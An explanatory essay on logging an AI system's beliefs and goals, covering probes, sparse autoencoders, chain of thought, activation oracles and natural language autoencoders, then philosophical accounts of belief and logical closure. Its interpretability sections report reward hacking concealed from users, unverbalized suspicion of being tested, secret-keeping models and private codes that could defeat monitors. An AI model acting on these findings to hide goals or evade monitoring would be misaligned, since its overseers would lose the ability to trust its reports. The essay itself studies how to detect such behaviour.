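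### Probes trained on known facts

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from a network's activations. Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer and test it on new ones. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used probes on models given text about small artificial worlds. In one world, the text gave the contents of several beakers and then described changes to them. For each beaker, the probe chose the best match from a list of every possible amount and color.

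Another case is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) reports that probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Researchers also changed the activations so that the probe would read a black piece as white. The network then produced moves that suited the altered board, so it was using the information the probe had found.

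A standard probe finds only what its designer trained it to look for. Training it also requires known answers, which are easy to get for a board game but hard to get for most of what a deployed model might believe. The results also depend on the categories the designer chooses. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that Othello probes give very different results when they classify positions by "my turn" and "your turn" instead of by black and white. An observer of the chess program faces a similar choice between "I win" and "White wins".

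Probes target belief-like states, but they may not distinguish belief from similar attitudes. Friedman and Duede's example is acceptance, which means treating a proposition as settled when acting, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent while preparing the defense. Unlike belief, which should change only with the evidence, acceptance changes with the practical stakes. A probe trained on sentences labeled true or false could respond to either state.

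### Propositional probes

Training a separate probe for every proposition soon becomes impractical. With 50 names and 20 countries, there are 1,000 propositions of the form "this person lives in that country". *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) avoids this by detecting the parts of a proposition, such as names and countries, and then testing which belong together. The method has four steps, illustrated here with a model that reads "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru."

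1. A name probe examines the activation at every token. It has one direction for each name on its list and picks the name whose direction matches best, or nothing if every match is below a threshold. It finds "Greg" and "Laura".
2. A country probe does the same and finds "Italy" and "Peru".
3. A binding test compares each country with each name. "Italy" scores higher with "Greg" than with "Laura".
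4. The program outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and, by the same comparison, LivesIn(Laura, Peru).

The binding test relies on earlier work showing that an activation is roughly the sum of a part that represents the word and a part that works like a tag shared by words that belong together. For example, the activations for "Greg" and "Italy" both contain tag 0, while those for "Laura" and "Peru" contain tag 1.

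To find where the model stores these tags, Feng and colleagues first erased them by moving both tags to their midpoint. This reduced the average probability the model gave to the right country to chance level, 0.5. They then calculated how the probability of the right country would change if they nudged a name's activation in one direction and a country's in another. The probability rises when the two directions match as tags. Its second derivative with respect to the two nudges gives a matrix of matching directions. The matrix's 50 strongest dimensions, out of 5,120, form the "binding subspace" in which the method compares names with countries.

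The researchers tested the method on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text contained six propositions, giving a country, an occupation and a favorite food for each of two people. The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. For comparison, they asked the model direct questions such as "What is the occupation of John?"

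The table gives the Jaccard index, with the exact-match score in brackets. The Jaccard index is the number of correct propositions divided by the number of distinct propositions in the output and the answer key combined. If the probes get five propositions right and one wrong, the index is 5/7, or about 0.71. The exact-match score is the share of texts with all six propositions right and nothing extra.

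| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.99 (0.97) |
| Short stories | 0.98 (0.93) | 0.90 (0.55) |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 (0.40) | 0.78 (0.26) |
| Stories after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.48 (0.04) | 0.90 (0.55) |
| Spanish, with a model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.09) |

When the model was cooperating, asking it worked at least as well as using the probes. The probes did better when something made the model's answers diverge from the text it had read, which is also when an observer most needs a log. The probes still made at least one mistake in nearly half of the stories.

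In another test, the text stated the genders of two people in stereotypically male or female jobs. The probes were less biased than the model's answers but still showed some bias. The stereotype therefore seems to affect both how the model links a person to a gender and how it answers.

The method can output pairs that nobody listed, such as Greg and Italy, but each name and country must be on a list. It doesn't detect the relation between them. It writes "LivesIn" because the second item is a country, and none of the four steps checks for "not". A sentence saying that Greg had left Italy, or had never lived there, might produce the same entry as one saying that he lives there. In a text about three people, the binding scores also did not clearly separate the second person from the third. All the entries are belief-like, since they describe how the model interprets the text.

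### Sparse autoencoders and written reasoning

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts in a network's activations without being given a list of them. It is a second network that learns to reproduce those activations after passing them through a very large middle layer, where only a few units may be active at once. The largest one in a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude did much of the interpreting. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation made Claude talk about the bridge repeatedly.

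Running such a network alongside a model would produce a list of active features at each token. Chalmers calls this feature logging, and sees it as a step toward thought logging because it can turn up concepts that nobody expected. But a list of concepts, such as "kill" and "humans", does not give the proposition, so he suggests adding a binding test like Feng and colleagues'. It is also unclear whether the features identify attitudes. A "sycophancy" feature is active when the model flatters someone, but a model can flatter without having the goal of being sycophantic, or even the concept of sycophancy.

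Written reasoning, or chain of thought, needs much less interpretation. A model that works through a problem in words may write "my goal is to win" or "this is probably a trap". Each sentence already contains an attitude and a proposition, which nobody had to list beforehand. Of the methods Chalmers assesses, this one covers the widest range of attitudes. An observer who copied these sentences into a log would still miss whatever the model didn't write down, and some of the sentences may be inaccurate. The method also suits only systems that reason in writing. If a system reaches its answer without written steps, any steps it writes afterward played no part in that answer.

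### Models that put activations into words

A newer group of methods trains one language model to describe another's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a model to answer questions about the original's activations. Each question is ordinary text with placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations at those positions. The training tasks include answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, and guessing the words before or after a passage.

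They then tried the oracles on models with secrets that did not appear in the input. Twenty of these models had learned to play a version of the game Taboo, in which they gave hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Other models had learned facts about invented people. Given the activations for little more than a person's name, oracles for three open models correctly identified a detail such as the person's favorite food or sport about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. The open models gave the right answer over 80% of the time when asked directly.

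An observer can query an oracle directly about an attitude. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, presenting the two options in both orders in case the oracle is biased toward the one listed last. Querying an oracle is close to the search-and-query process that Chalmers suggested for keeping a log finite.

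But Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and do not express uncertainty. In tests by Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, scoring each candidate answer on a prepared list improved both accuracy and confidence estimates, but this method cannot find an answer that nobody expected. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to report a belief is weak evidence that the belief is absent.

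Natural language autoencoders can describe a model's activations without being given a question about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. The verbalizer receives more reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models.

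The descriptions contained some beliefs the models had not expressed. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined, without mentioning any suspicion that it was being tested. The verbalizer's text for its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In another experiment, a system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the descriptions.

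They also contain made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of checkable claims about the input text were false, and that further training did not reduce that share. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were right more often than those that didn't. An observer might therefore log only the claims that recur.

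A verbalizer could produce a plausible description by recovering the input text and guessing the rest. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a verbalizer that starts from the same base model as its target also shares that model's expectations. The best evidence against this explanation comes from Taboo models with different secret words. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three such models processed the same text, and the descriptions of their activations gave three different answers, which the text alone cannot explain. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports recovering the secret word for most Taboo models by describing the difference between their activations and those of the original model.

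### Whether any method recovers goals

Activation-to-text methods produce statements about goals. In the Taboo tests, an oracle could describe a model's aim of getting the user to guess a word. Natural language autoencoders also helped an auditing agent investigate a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it did so. The agent found the root cause without access to the training data.

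The most direct evidence concerns a plan Claude Opus 4.6 made while completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the description mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. At sufficient strength, this changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". So the state the description picked out affected what the model wrote later, as an intention should.

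It is harder to show that "plan", "goal" or "belief" is the right word for such a state. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that the reconstructor needs only enough information to find the activation. Suppose a description says that a state responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation. Replacing the second half with a false account of the state's purpose would then lower the score only if the new words moved the reconstruction away from the target. A log entry usually names the type of attitude in that second half.

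Experiments on artificial data give this worry some support. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that verbalizers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, in which false statements helped the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden messages in their own descriptions, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely harmed reconstruction. But paraphrase and translation preserve the meaning of a false statement, so this test would not catch a code made of false statements.

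Changing the model's activations provides a separate check, though it may not settle which attitude the model has. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the even-number experiment, the model gave more odd numbers. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that changing a representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward a particular output, would have the same effect.

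Friedman and Duede also discuss work outside these methods by the philosopher Williams, who studies two kinds of internal state, one that makes a model perform a task it has seen in examples and one that directly affects its choice of words. Williams finds that these states have some but not all features of intentions. To identify desires, Friedman and Duede think observers will need to see how a model behaves as its circumstances change, even if they have complete access to its internals. We can therefore expect these methods to suggest entries about goals, but an observer should test each one before labeling it a goal.

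### Propositions the network may never have put together

In Feng and colleagues' method, one probe finds "Greg" at one token, another finds "Italy" at a different token, and a program that the researchers wrote joins them into LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The network itself never outputs this proposition, so a critic could say that the proposition exists only in the program. The same worry applies to any powerful probe, because it can derive a fact from information that the network never combines.

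Millière and Buckner's use condition suggests answering this by changing the activations and checking whether the model's behavior changes to match. Feng and colleagues gave the model texts about three people and swapped the contents of the binding subspace between two of them. The model then answered as if those two had exchanged countries, so it relies on the same pairing information as the probes. When the researchers replaced the binding subspace with a random one of the same size, the Jaccard index on template sentences fell from 0.99 to 0.33, the score for finding all six facts but assigning three of them to the wrong person. The researchers' program does the joining, using the network's information about what to join.

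This reply does not show that the whole proposition is present in any one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on texts in which objects move between boxes. Probes of Llama-3.1-70B's activation at the final token found no consistent record of the boxes' overall state. Such a model may hold the pieces of an answer in different places and combine them only when a question requires it. A log entry giving the final contents of every box would then report an implicit belief, even if the model would answer every question about them correctly.

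Even if each entry is accurate, a log may also make the network seem more unified than it is. Millière and Buckner describe later studies of Othello-GPT, which indicate that it relies on many local rules that sometimes conflict. A log with an accurate entry for each of the 64 squares would look like a single, coherent picture of the board, which the network may not have.

### Several logs that fit the same agent

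The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine argued that all the behavioral evidence could fit both. Donald Davidson extended the problem to attitudes. In his version of radical interpretation, the interpreter has to work out what someone believes, wants and means from behavior alone, whereas Lewis allowed the interpreter every physical fact about Karl.

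*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies the argument to thought logging. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy all the constraints on interpretation, there may be no unique series of beliefs and desires to recover. The log's contents would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent bets on whether it will rain, and two observers write different logs.

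| | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that it will rain | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Value of a dollar if it rains | 1 | 0.25 |
| Value of a dollar if it stays dry | 1 | 1 |

A bet pays *r* dollars if it rains and *d* dollars if it stays dry. Its expected utility is 0.5*r* + 0.5*d* in Log A and 0.2*r* + 0.2*d* in Log B. The first is always 2.5 times the second, so the ranking of bets is the same in both logs. Giving the agent a weather forecast won't distinguish the logs either, because Bayes' rule changes the odds of rain by the same factor in both. And if the agent says that rain is "an even chance", an interpreter in Davidson's position still has to work out what the agent means by that.

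Access to the agent's internals can help observers choose between Log A and Log B. Suppose they find an internal number that is 0.5, changes with the forecast, and affects which bets the agent takes. Under Log A, this number is the agent's credence. Under Log B, it could be a combination of credence and the value of money, but then it should also change if umbrellas become more expensive, since that affects what a dollar is worth on a wet day. If the number responds only to evidence about the weather, Log A is the better interpretation.

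The constraints in the conference abstract already cover some of this, since they include how well an interpretation fits the agent's internal organization. Real cases are also less clear-cut than the rain example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that signs of evaluation awareness were more common on tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would show the same pattern. An observer could try to distinguish that state from evaluation awareness by using genuine requests that look artificial, and realistic tests that the model has other reasons to recognize. Such experiments rule out some rival interpretations, but only those that someone has thought to test.

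Some rival accounts of an agent's attitudes might agree on every input, output and internal change. Whether one of them is still the correct one depends on what attitudes are. For a representationalist, a belief is an internal state that carries certain information and plays a certain role, so facts about the network may determine which account is correct. For an interpretationist, a belief is whatever the best interpretation of the agent assigns to it, and two interpretations can be equally good. Chalmers acknowledges that theories based on use alone often fail to determine a single correct account, which is one reason many theorists now combine use with information. The abstract's conclusion is that we must either reject interpretationism or justify stricter constraints.

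Logs A and B give different chances of rain, but both imply that the agent is indifferent between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it stays dry. An observer who records only what tied interpretations have in common would still record that indifference.

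## How many further attitudes one belief implies

Observers may agree that an agent holds a belief but disagree about how many of its consequences the agent also believes. Chalmers remarks that anyone who believes *p* arguably believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Suppose Cynthia believes that her fridge is on. It follows that the fridge is on or it is raining, and that the fridge is on or Napoleon was Danish. Any sentence can come after the "or", so this one belief implies infinitely many sentences.

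### Counting the consequences

Many of those sentences are equivalent. "The fridge is on or it is raining" is true in exactly the same cases as "It is raining or the fridge is on", so a log needs only one entry for both. We can count the entries using a standard definition from logic, in which the proposition a sentence expresses is the set of truth assignments that make the sentence true (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015, *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*). A truth assignment gives a yes or no answer to every basic question under discussion, so it describes one possible situation.

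With *n* yes/no facts, there are 2^n possible situations. One proposition implies another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. Suppose a belief is true in *k* situations. Each of its consequences must also be true in those *k*, but can be true or false in each of the remaining 2^n − k, so the belief has 2^(2^n − k) consequences.

If the only facts are whether the fridge is on (*p*) and whether it is raining (*q*), there are four situations, and *p* is true in two of them. The formula gives 2^(4 − 2) = 4 consequences of *p*. They are *p* itself, "*p* or *q*", "*p* or not *q*", and the trivial proposition that is true in all four situations. However many facts there are, every consequence of *p* is equivalent to "*p* or" something, so Chalmers's pattern covers them all.

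Whatever the number of facts, *p* alone is true in half the situations. Its consequences multiply as follows.

| Yes/no facts | Possible situations | Consequences of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^512, or about 10^154 |

Physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write out the last list. More specific beliefs have even more consequences, because they are true in fewer situations. If Cynthia had a definite view on all ten facts, her beliefs would fit only one situation and have 2^1,023 consequences.

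Beliefs together also have consequences that none of them has alone. Suppose there are eight possible situations, which differ only in whether the fridge is on, whether the beer is cold and whether it is raining. Cynthia believes that the fridge is on, and that if the fridge is on, the beer is cold. The first belief is true in four situations and has 16 consequences, while the second is true in six and has four. They share only the trivial proposition, so separately they have 19 consequences. Both beliefs are true in only two situations, so together they have 2^6 = 64 consequences. The other 45, including "the beer is cold", require both beliefs.

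The formula assumes a finite list of yes/no facts, but one belief about a quantity can imply infinitely many. The name Cynthia comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whose *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) describes a Cynthia who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She would also agree that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and so on forever, and no two of these propositions are equivalent.

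The number of beliefs is still huge if we leave large numbers aside. Schwitzgebel imagines describing the same beers by nine variables, such as location, price and brand, each with ten possible values. This gives a billion closely related beliefs about the contents of one fridge. If Cynthia stored only 1% of them separately, she would still need ten million entries.

### Recording credences

A log of credences must record the probability of every situation except one, which follows from the rest because the probabilities add up to 1. Ten facts give 1,024 situations, so the log needs 1,023 numbers. These determine the credence of every proposition about the ten facts, because a proposition's credence is the sum of the probabilities of the situations in which it is true. But each further fact roughly doubles the number required, and 20 facts would need 1,048,575.

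A single credence determines much less. If Cynthia's credence that the fridge is on is 0.8, and her credences obey the laws of probability, her credence that the fridge is on or it is raining could be anything from 0.8 to 1. It cannot be lower because the second proposition is true whenever the first is.

This guarantee disappears when several beliefs are combined. In a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing. If any credence above 0.99 counts as a belief, someone who knows the odds believes of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but the same person is certain that one will. Schwitzgebel, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief, reports that some people find it intuitive to say that a rational ticket holder may regard the matter as open and not believe that the ticket will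 lose. A designer who instead defines belief as high credence can accept what each recorded belief implies on its own, but not everything the beliefs imply together.

### Closure and logical omniscience

Closure is the principle that whoever believes some propositions also believes everything they entail. The standard logical model of belief, which Klassen and colleagues trace to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work, implies closure. The model represents an agent's uncertainty as a set of possible worlds, one for each way things could be as far as the agent can tell. The agent believes whatever is true in all of these worlds. Anything that follows from the agent's beliefs is also true in all of them, so the agent believes it too.

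Logicians call this property logical omniscience. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* explains that the term covers a group of closure conditions, one of which is that the agent knows every logically valid sentence. This condition applies regardless of the sentence's length or the agent's memory, reasoning ability or available time.

According to Klassen and colleagues, a reviewer of Hintikka's book in 1964 was largely favorable but found the model much too strong, and Max Hocutt wrote in 1972 that real people are "logically obtuse". Hintikka had mentioned a weaker reading, in which the model describes what follows from an agent's knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, but he did not favor it. Hector Levesque adopted that reading in 1984 under the name "implicit belief" and proposed a different logic for explicit beliefs.

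A hard theorem shows why critics find closure implausible. The Peano axioms are a short list of assumptions about the whole numbers, for example that every number has a successor. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, calls it absurd that someone who knows these axioms should thereby know all their theorems. One of these theorems is that every whole number is the sum of four squares, as 7 is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1. A student who accepts the axioms may suspect that this theorem is false and spend an afternoon looking for a counterexample. Someone who had recorded the theorem as one of the student's beliefs would not have predicted the search. Parikh also connects the problem with Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates's answer suggests that we learn nothing from deduction. Closure has the same consequence, because we would already believe any theorem we could prove from our premises.

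The counts above do not reflect this problem. On the usual view, mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so the four-squares theorem and "1 + 1 = 2" both express the trivial proposition on Cynthia's list. Counting sentences separately would distinguish them but make the list infinite again.

By contrast, it seems odd to deny that Cynthia believes a trivial disjunction, such as that the fridge is on or it is raining. She may never have considered it, but she would agree at once if asked, and would be surprised to learn that neither part was true. If she has never heard of muons, though, she can hardly believe that the fridge is on or muons are leptons, even if she might accept that the sentence is true because its first half is. Closure treats the fridge-or-rain disjunction and the theorem alike, but most people would want to count only the disjunction as a belief.

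### Core and tacit beliefs

Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations distinguish core beliefs, which a person stores, from tacit beliefs, which the person can swiftly derive from the core ones. The distinction arose from the observation that people cannot store every belief we ascribe to them, which Schwitzgebel credits to Hartry Field (1978) and William Lycan (1986), among others. In Schwitzgebel's example, Cynthia stores the belief that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. From this she can quickly conclude that there are fewer than five and, since she knows that Lucky Lager is a beer, that there is beer in the fridge.

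*Constructive Belief and Rational Representation* (Doyle, 1989) describes a similar distinction, common in artificial intelligence, between "manifest" beliefs, which an agent holds in memory, and "constructive" beliefs, which it rebuilds each time it needs them.

On this account Cynthia tacitly believes the trivial disjunction, since deriving it takes one easy step, but the student does not believe the four-squares theorem, because its proof is long. Swiftness is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp boundary between what a person tacitly believes and what they could merely work out. Swiftness also depends on the agent. A computer can test a hundred-digit number for divisibility by 3 faster than a person can read it, so two agents with the same stored beliefs could have very different tacit beliefs. Klassen and colleagues grade beliefs by the effort needed to reach them instead of setting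 a single cutoff.

Schwitzgebel argues that swift derivability is too loose a test of what someone believes. A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The digits of 112 add up to 4, so 112 is not divisible by 3. Anyone who knows the rule can derive this in a moment, but most of them would not seem to have believed it until they did the sum.

Contradictory beliefs imply every proposition. Suppose Cynthia has stored "the fridge is on" and, after a puzzling noise, also "the fridge is not on". From the first she can derive "the fridge is on or Napoleon was Danish", a trivial disjunction that introduces an unrelated claim. Combining that with the second belief gives "Napoleon was Danish". She could derive any other conclusion the same way, so she would tacitly believe everything. In the counting formula, *k* is 0 because contradictory beliefs are true in no situation,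 so every proposition is a consequence.

Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone could find out which beliefs are core. Cynthia may store "there's beer in the fridge" and derive "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge" when she needs it, or the other way around. She may store both or neither. We might compare how quickly she answers questions about each, but her response times also depend on things other than storage, such as how long she takes to understand the words. This is a serious difficulty for logging a person's core beliefs, and probably a language model's. It does not arise for AGENT0 or BeliefBank, because anyone can inspect their stored beliefs.

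A person may instead store something more like a map than a list of sentences. As Schwitzgebel notes in the encyclopedia, moving a mountain on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the walk to an oasis, without a separate inference. A diagram of the solar system likewise shows that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten and so on. On this view, tacit beliefs need no explanation, but it is harder to explain how someone can fail to notice a consequence, or hold inconsistent beliefs without keeping several maps. A map may also have to show a definite number of lakes where a sentence could say only that there are some.

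### Beliefs and dispositions to believe

The case of 112 illustrates the distinction that the philosopher Robert Audi drew in 1994 between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe. A person already has a dispositional belief, though it may be inactive. A disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief under the right conditions. If it is raining, someone standing at a window with closed eyes is disposed to believe that it is, but will not believe it until they open their eyes. Similarly, a person who knows the digit-sum rule is disposed to believe that 112 is not divisible by 3.

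Already believing something and being able to work it out predict different behavior. Someone who already believes that 112 is not divisible by 3 can use the fact immediately, for instance to reject a plan for dividing 112 guests into three equal groups. Someone who would believe it only after doing the division may agree to the plan and regret it later. A log that recorded both as beliefs would not show this difference.

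It is less clear how the distinction applies to the trivial disjunction. Cynthia has never combined "the fridge is on" with "it is raining", which suggests that she is only disposed to believe the disjunction. If so, the same may be true of "fewer than 16,423,300 beers". Applying the distinction this strictly would remove nearly all tacit beliefs from a log. Schwitzgebel concludes that defenders of stored beliefs need a different distinction, since they want to count the beer claim as a belief but not 112.

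### Beliefs that follow from nothing stored

All the beliefs considered so far are either stored or derivable from something stored. Dennett's chess computer seems to have one that is neither. Its program contains many specific strategies, and the way they work together makes it nearly always try to bring its queen out early. But Schwitzgebel explains that "get the queen out early" does not appear in the program, and that the computer could not quickly derive it from anything that does.

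On Dennett's view, the computer can still count as believing that it should get its queen out early, because attributing that belief helps predict its moves. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, summarizes Dennett's position as the claim that beliefs and desires need not be internal states that help produce behavior. An observer who took this view would therefore record some beliefs that someone reading the computer's store would never find, even with unlimited time to work out what its contents imply.

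This approach sensibly leaves out the hard theorem, because attributing it to the student makes the predictions worse. The trivial disjunction is accurate but adds nothing to predictions based on "the fridge is on", so an observer has little reason to record it. However, accepting the chess example creates a problem for the view that beliefs are stored representations. Schwitzgebel warns that this view risks collapsing into one of its rivals if every belief-like pattern of behavior counts as a belief, whatever the system stores.

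### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel defends one of those rivals, dispositionalism, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He argues that believing something is just being disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways. A person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them and think less of a friend's taste if the friend wears them. Nobody can complete the list of these dispositions, since new circumstances always add to it. For example, someone who wanted to repel a suitor might wear plaid dungarees because of this belief.

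Believing something includes being disposed to form new beliefs that follow from it. A person with no tendency to draw any consequences from "plaid dungarees are hideous" would lack part of what it takes to believe it. Someone who reads a belief in an agent's log can therefore expect the agent to draw the obvious conclusions, even if the log doesn't list them.

Schwitzgebel regards the question of how many beliefs a person has stored as a "pseudopuzzle" that arises only if we take beliefs to be separate items in the mind. He compares beliefs with personality traits. We can call someone an extravert without asking how many pieces of extraversion they contain. A person can also match a belief only partly. His earlier paper *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* argues that in some "in-between" cases, neither ascribing the belief nor denying it is quite right. A student who has followed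 half the proof of the four-squares theorem might be such a case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwitzgebel leaves it partly to the person ascribing the belief to judge how close a match the context requires.

He extends the idea to language models with a variant of belief that does not require consciousness. In this sense, a model might believe that cobalt is two elements to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It would have to say so consistently when asked and use the fact in other answers where it was relevant. An observer can test this for any consequence of a belief by asking the model about it directly and then setting a task that depends on it. This shows whether the model has the dispositions, but not whether it had drawn the conclusion before the test.

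Other philosophers reject dispositionalism. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Against dispositionalism*, hold that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that a theory of belief should describe how people acquire, store and change them. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that dispositionalism fails even with Schwitzgebel's refinements, and that people store beliefs in various formats. The dispute matters more to an observer who wants to correct an agent's mistaken belief than to one who only wants to predict what the agent will say. An observer can predict that Cynthia will offer a guest a beer without knowing what she has stored, but removing a false belief from a program may require finding the entry that produces it.

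### Stalnaker's defense of closure

Robert Stalnaker accepts closure. In his theory, the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. If Cynthia believes that the fridge is on and the beer is cold, two of the eight situations remain open, one with rain and one without. All 64 consequences are then partial descriptions of a single state of mind, so she does not need 64 separate items to believe them.

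This theory has trouble explaining how someone can doubt a hard theorem. Schwitzgebel notes that it makes believing that 1 + 1 = 2 the same as believing that the cosine of 0 is 1, which seems absurd. Stalnaker replies that mathematical beliefs are about sentences. On his view, a student who doubts the four-squares theorem is unsure whether a certain sentence, which could have meant something else, expresses a truth. According to Schwitzgebel, few philosophers have followed Stalnaker.

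Closure causes the same problem for beliefs about sentences. Suppose the student believes that the sentences stating the axioms are true, and that the rules of proof never lead from truth to falsehood. In every situation where both beliefs are correct, the sentence stating the theorem is also true. Closure therefore implies that the student believes this sentence is true, which again leaves the doubt unexplained.

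Stalnaker also explains reasoning as integrating separate dispositions to act, according to *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a thesis that defends him. Cynthia's belief that the fridge is on may guide her when she pays the electricity bill, while her belief that a working fridge keeps beer cold guides her when she shops. Each belief has its own consequences, 19 in all, but she may not act on "the beer is cold" until she combines the two. Stalnaker did not think a theory of knowledge could ignore this activity. He wrote in 1991, in a passage that Klassen and colleagues quote, that information processing is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent".

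In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) develop the idea for credences. They represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each for a different kind of choice. As the agent's attention shifts, further batches of "obvious" logical information become available. The student can then see easy consequences while still doubting the theorem, but someone has to specify what is obvious. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would like a model that doesn't assume everything is instantly accessible and doesn't depend on how the agent's mind is built, but he thinks it is not obvious that such a model exists.

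### How large each log would be

Cynthia's two beliefs about the fridge show how much the accounts disagree. In the table, she has stored both beliefs but has not yet concluded that the beer is cold, and equivalent sentences count once.

| Account of belief | Entries with three facts | Entries with ten facts |
|---|---|---|
| Core beliefs only, or Audi's distinction applied strictly | 2 | 2 |
| Core and tacit beliefs (Field, Lycan) | From 2 to 64, depending on what counts as swift | From 2 to 2^768 |
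| Closure within each belief, before Cynthia combines them | 19 | About 2^512 |
| Full closure (Stalnaker, after she combines them) | 64 | 2^768 |
| Whatever best predicts behavior (Dennett) | No fixed number, and possibly some outside the 64 | No fixed number |
| Patterns of dispositions (Schwitzgebel) | No definite number | No definite number |

Adding seven facts to the list leaves the first row unchanged because Cynthia has not stored anything new. The rows that use closure still grow, since each new fact can come after "or" in an implied belief. An observer using full closure could therefore lengthen Cynthia's log just by adding a fact about the weather in Peru to the list.

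## Storing a small set of beliefs and deriving the rest

A log can cover implied beliefs without listing them. The most direct way is to store a belief base, a finite set of beliefs that need not contain everything that follows from them, and to derive an implied belief only when someone asks about it. Cynthia's log would then have two entries, "the fridge is on" and "if the fridge is on, the beer is cold". If someone asked whether her beliefs imply that the beer is cold, a program would derive the answer from them and could then discard it. A new fact about the weather in Peru would not lengthen the log.

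Working programs have little alternative to storing a small set of beliefs and deriving the rest. Most theories of how beliefs should change assume a set of beliefs that already contains all its consequences. *Formalizing a Deductively Open Belief Space* points out that such a set is hard or impossible for an implemented system to produce, and starts from a base of hypotheses instead.

A base does not determine whether Cynthia already believed the beer was cold before the program derived it. Logicians have proposed several definitions of explicit belief, which give different answers even for a base as small as hers.

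### Levesque's situations

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) defines explicit belief using "situations". These are like possible worlds, except that a sentence can also be both true and false in a situation, or neither. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every situation that the agent's beliefs allow. Implicit belief is still defined using ordinary possible worlds, so it includes everything that follows from the agent's explicit beliefs.

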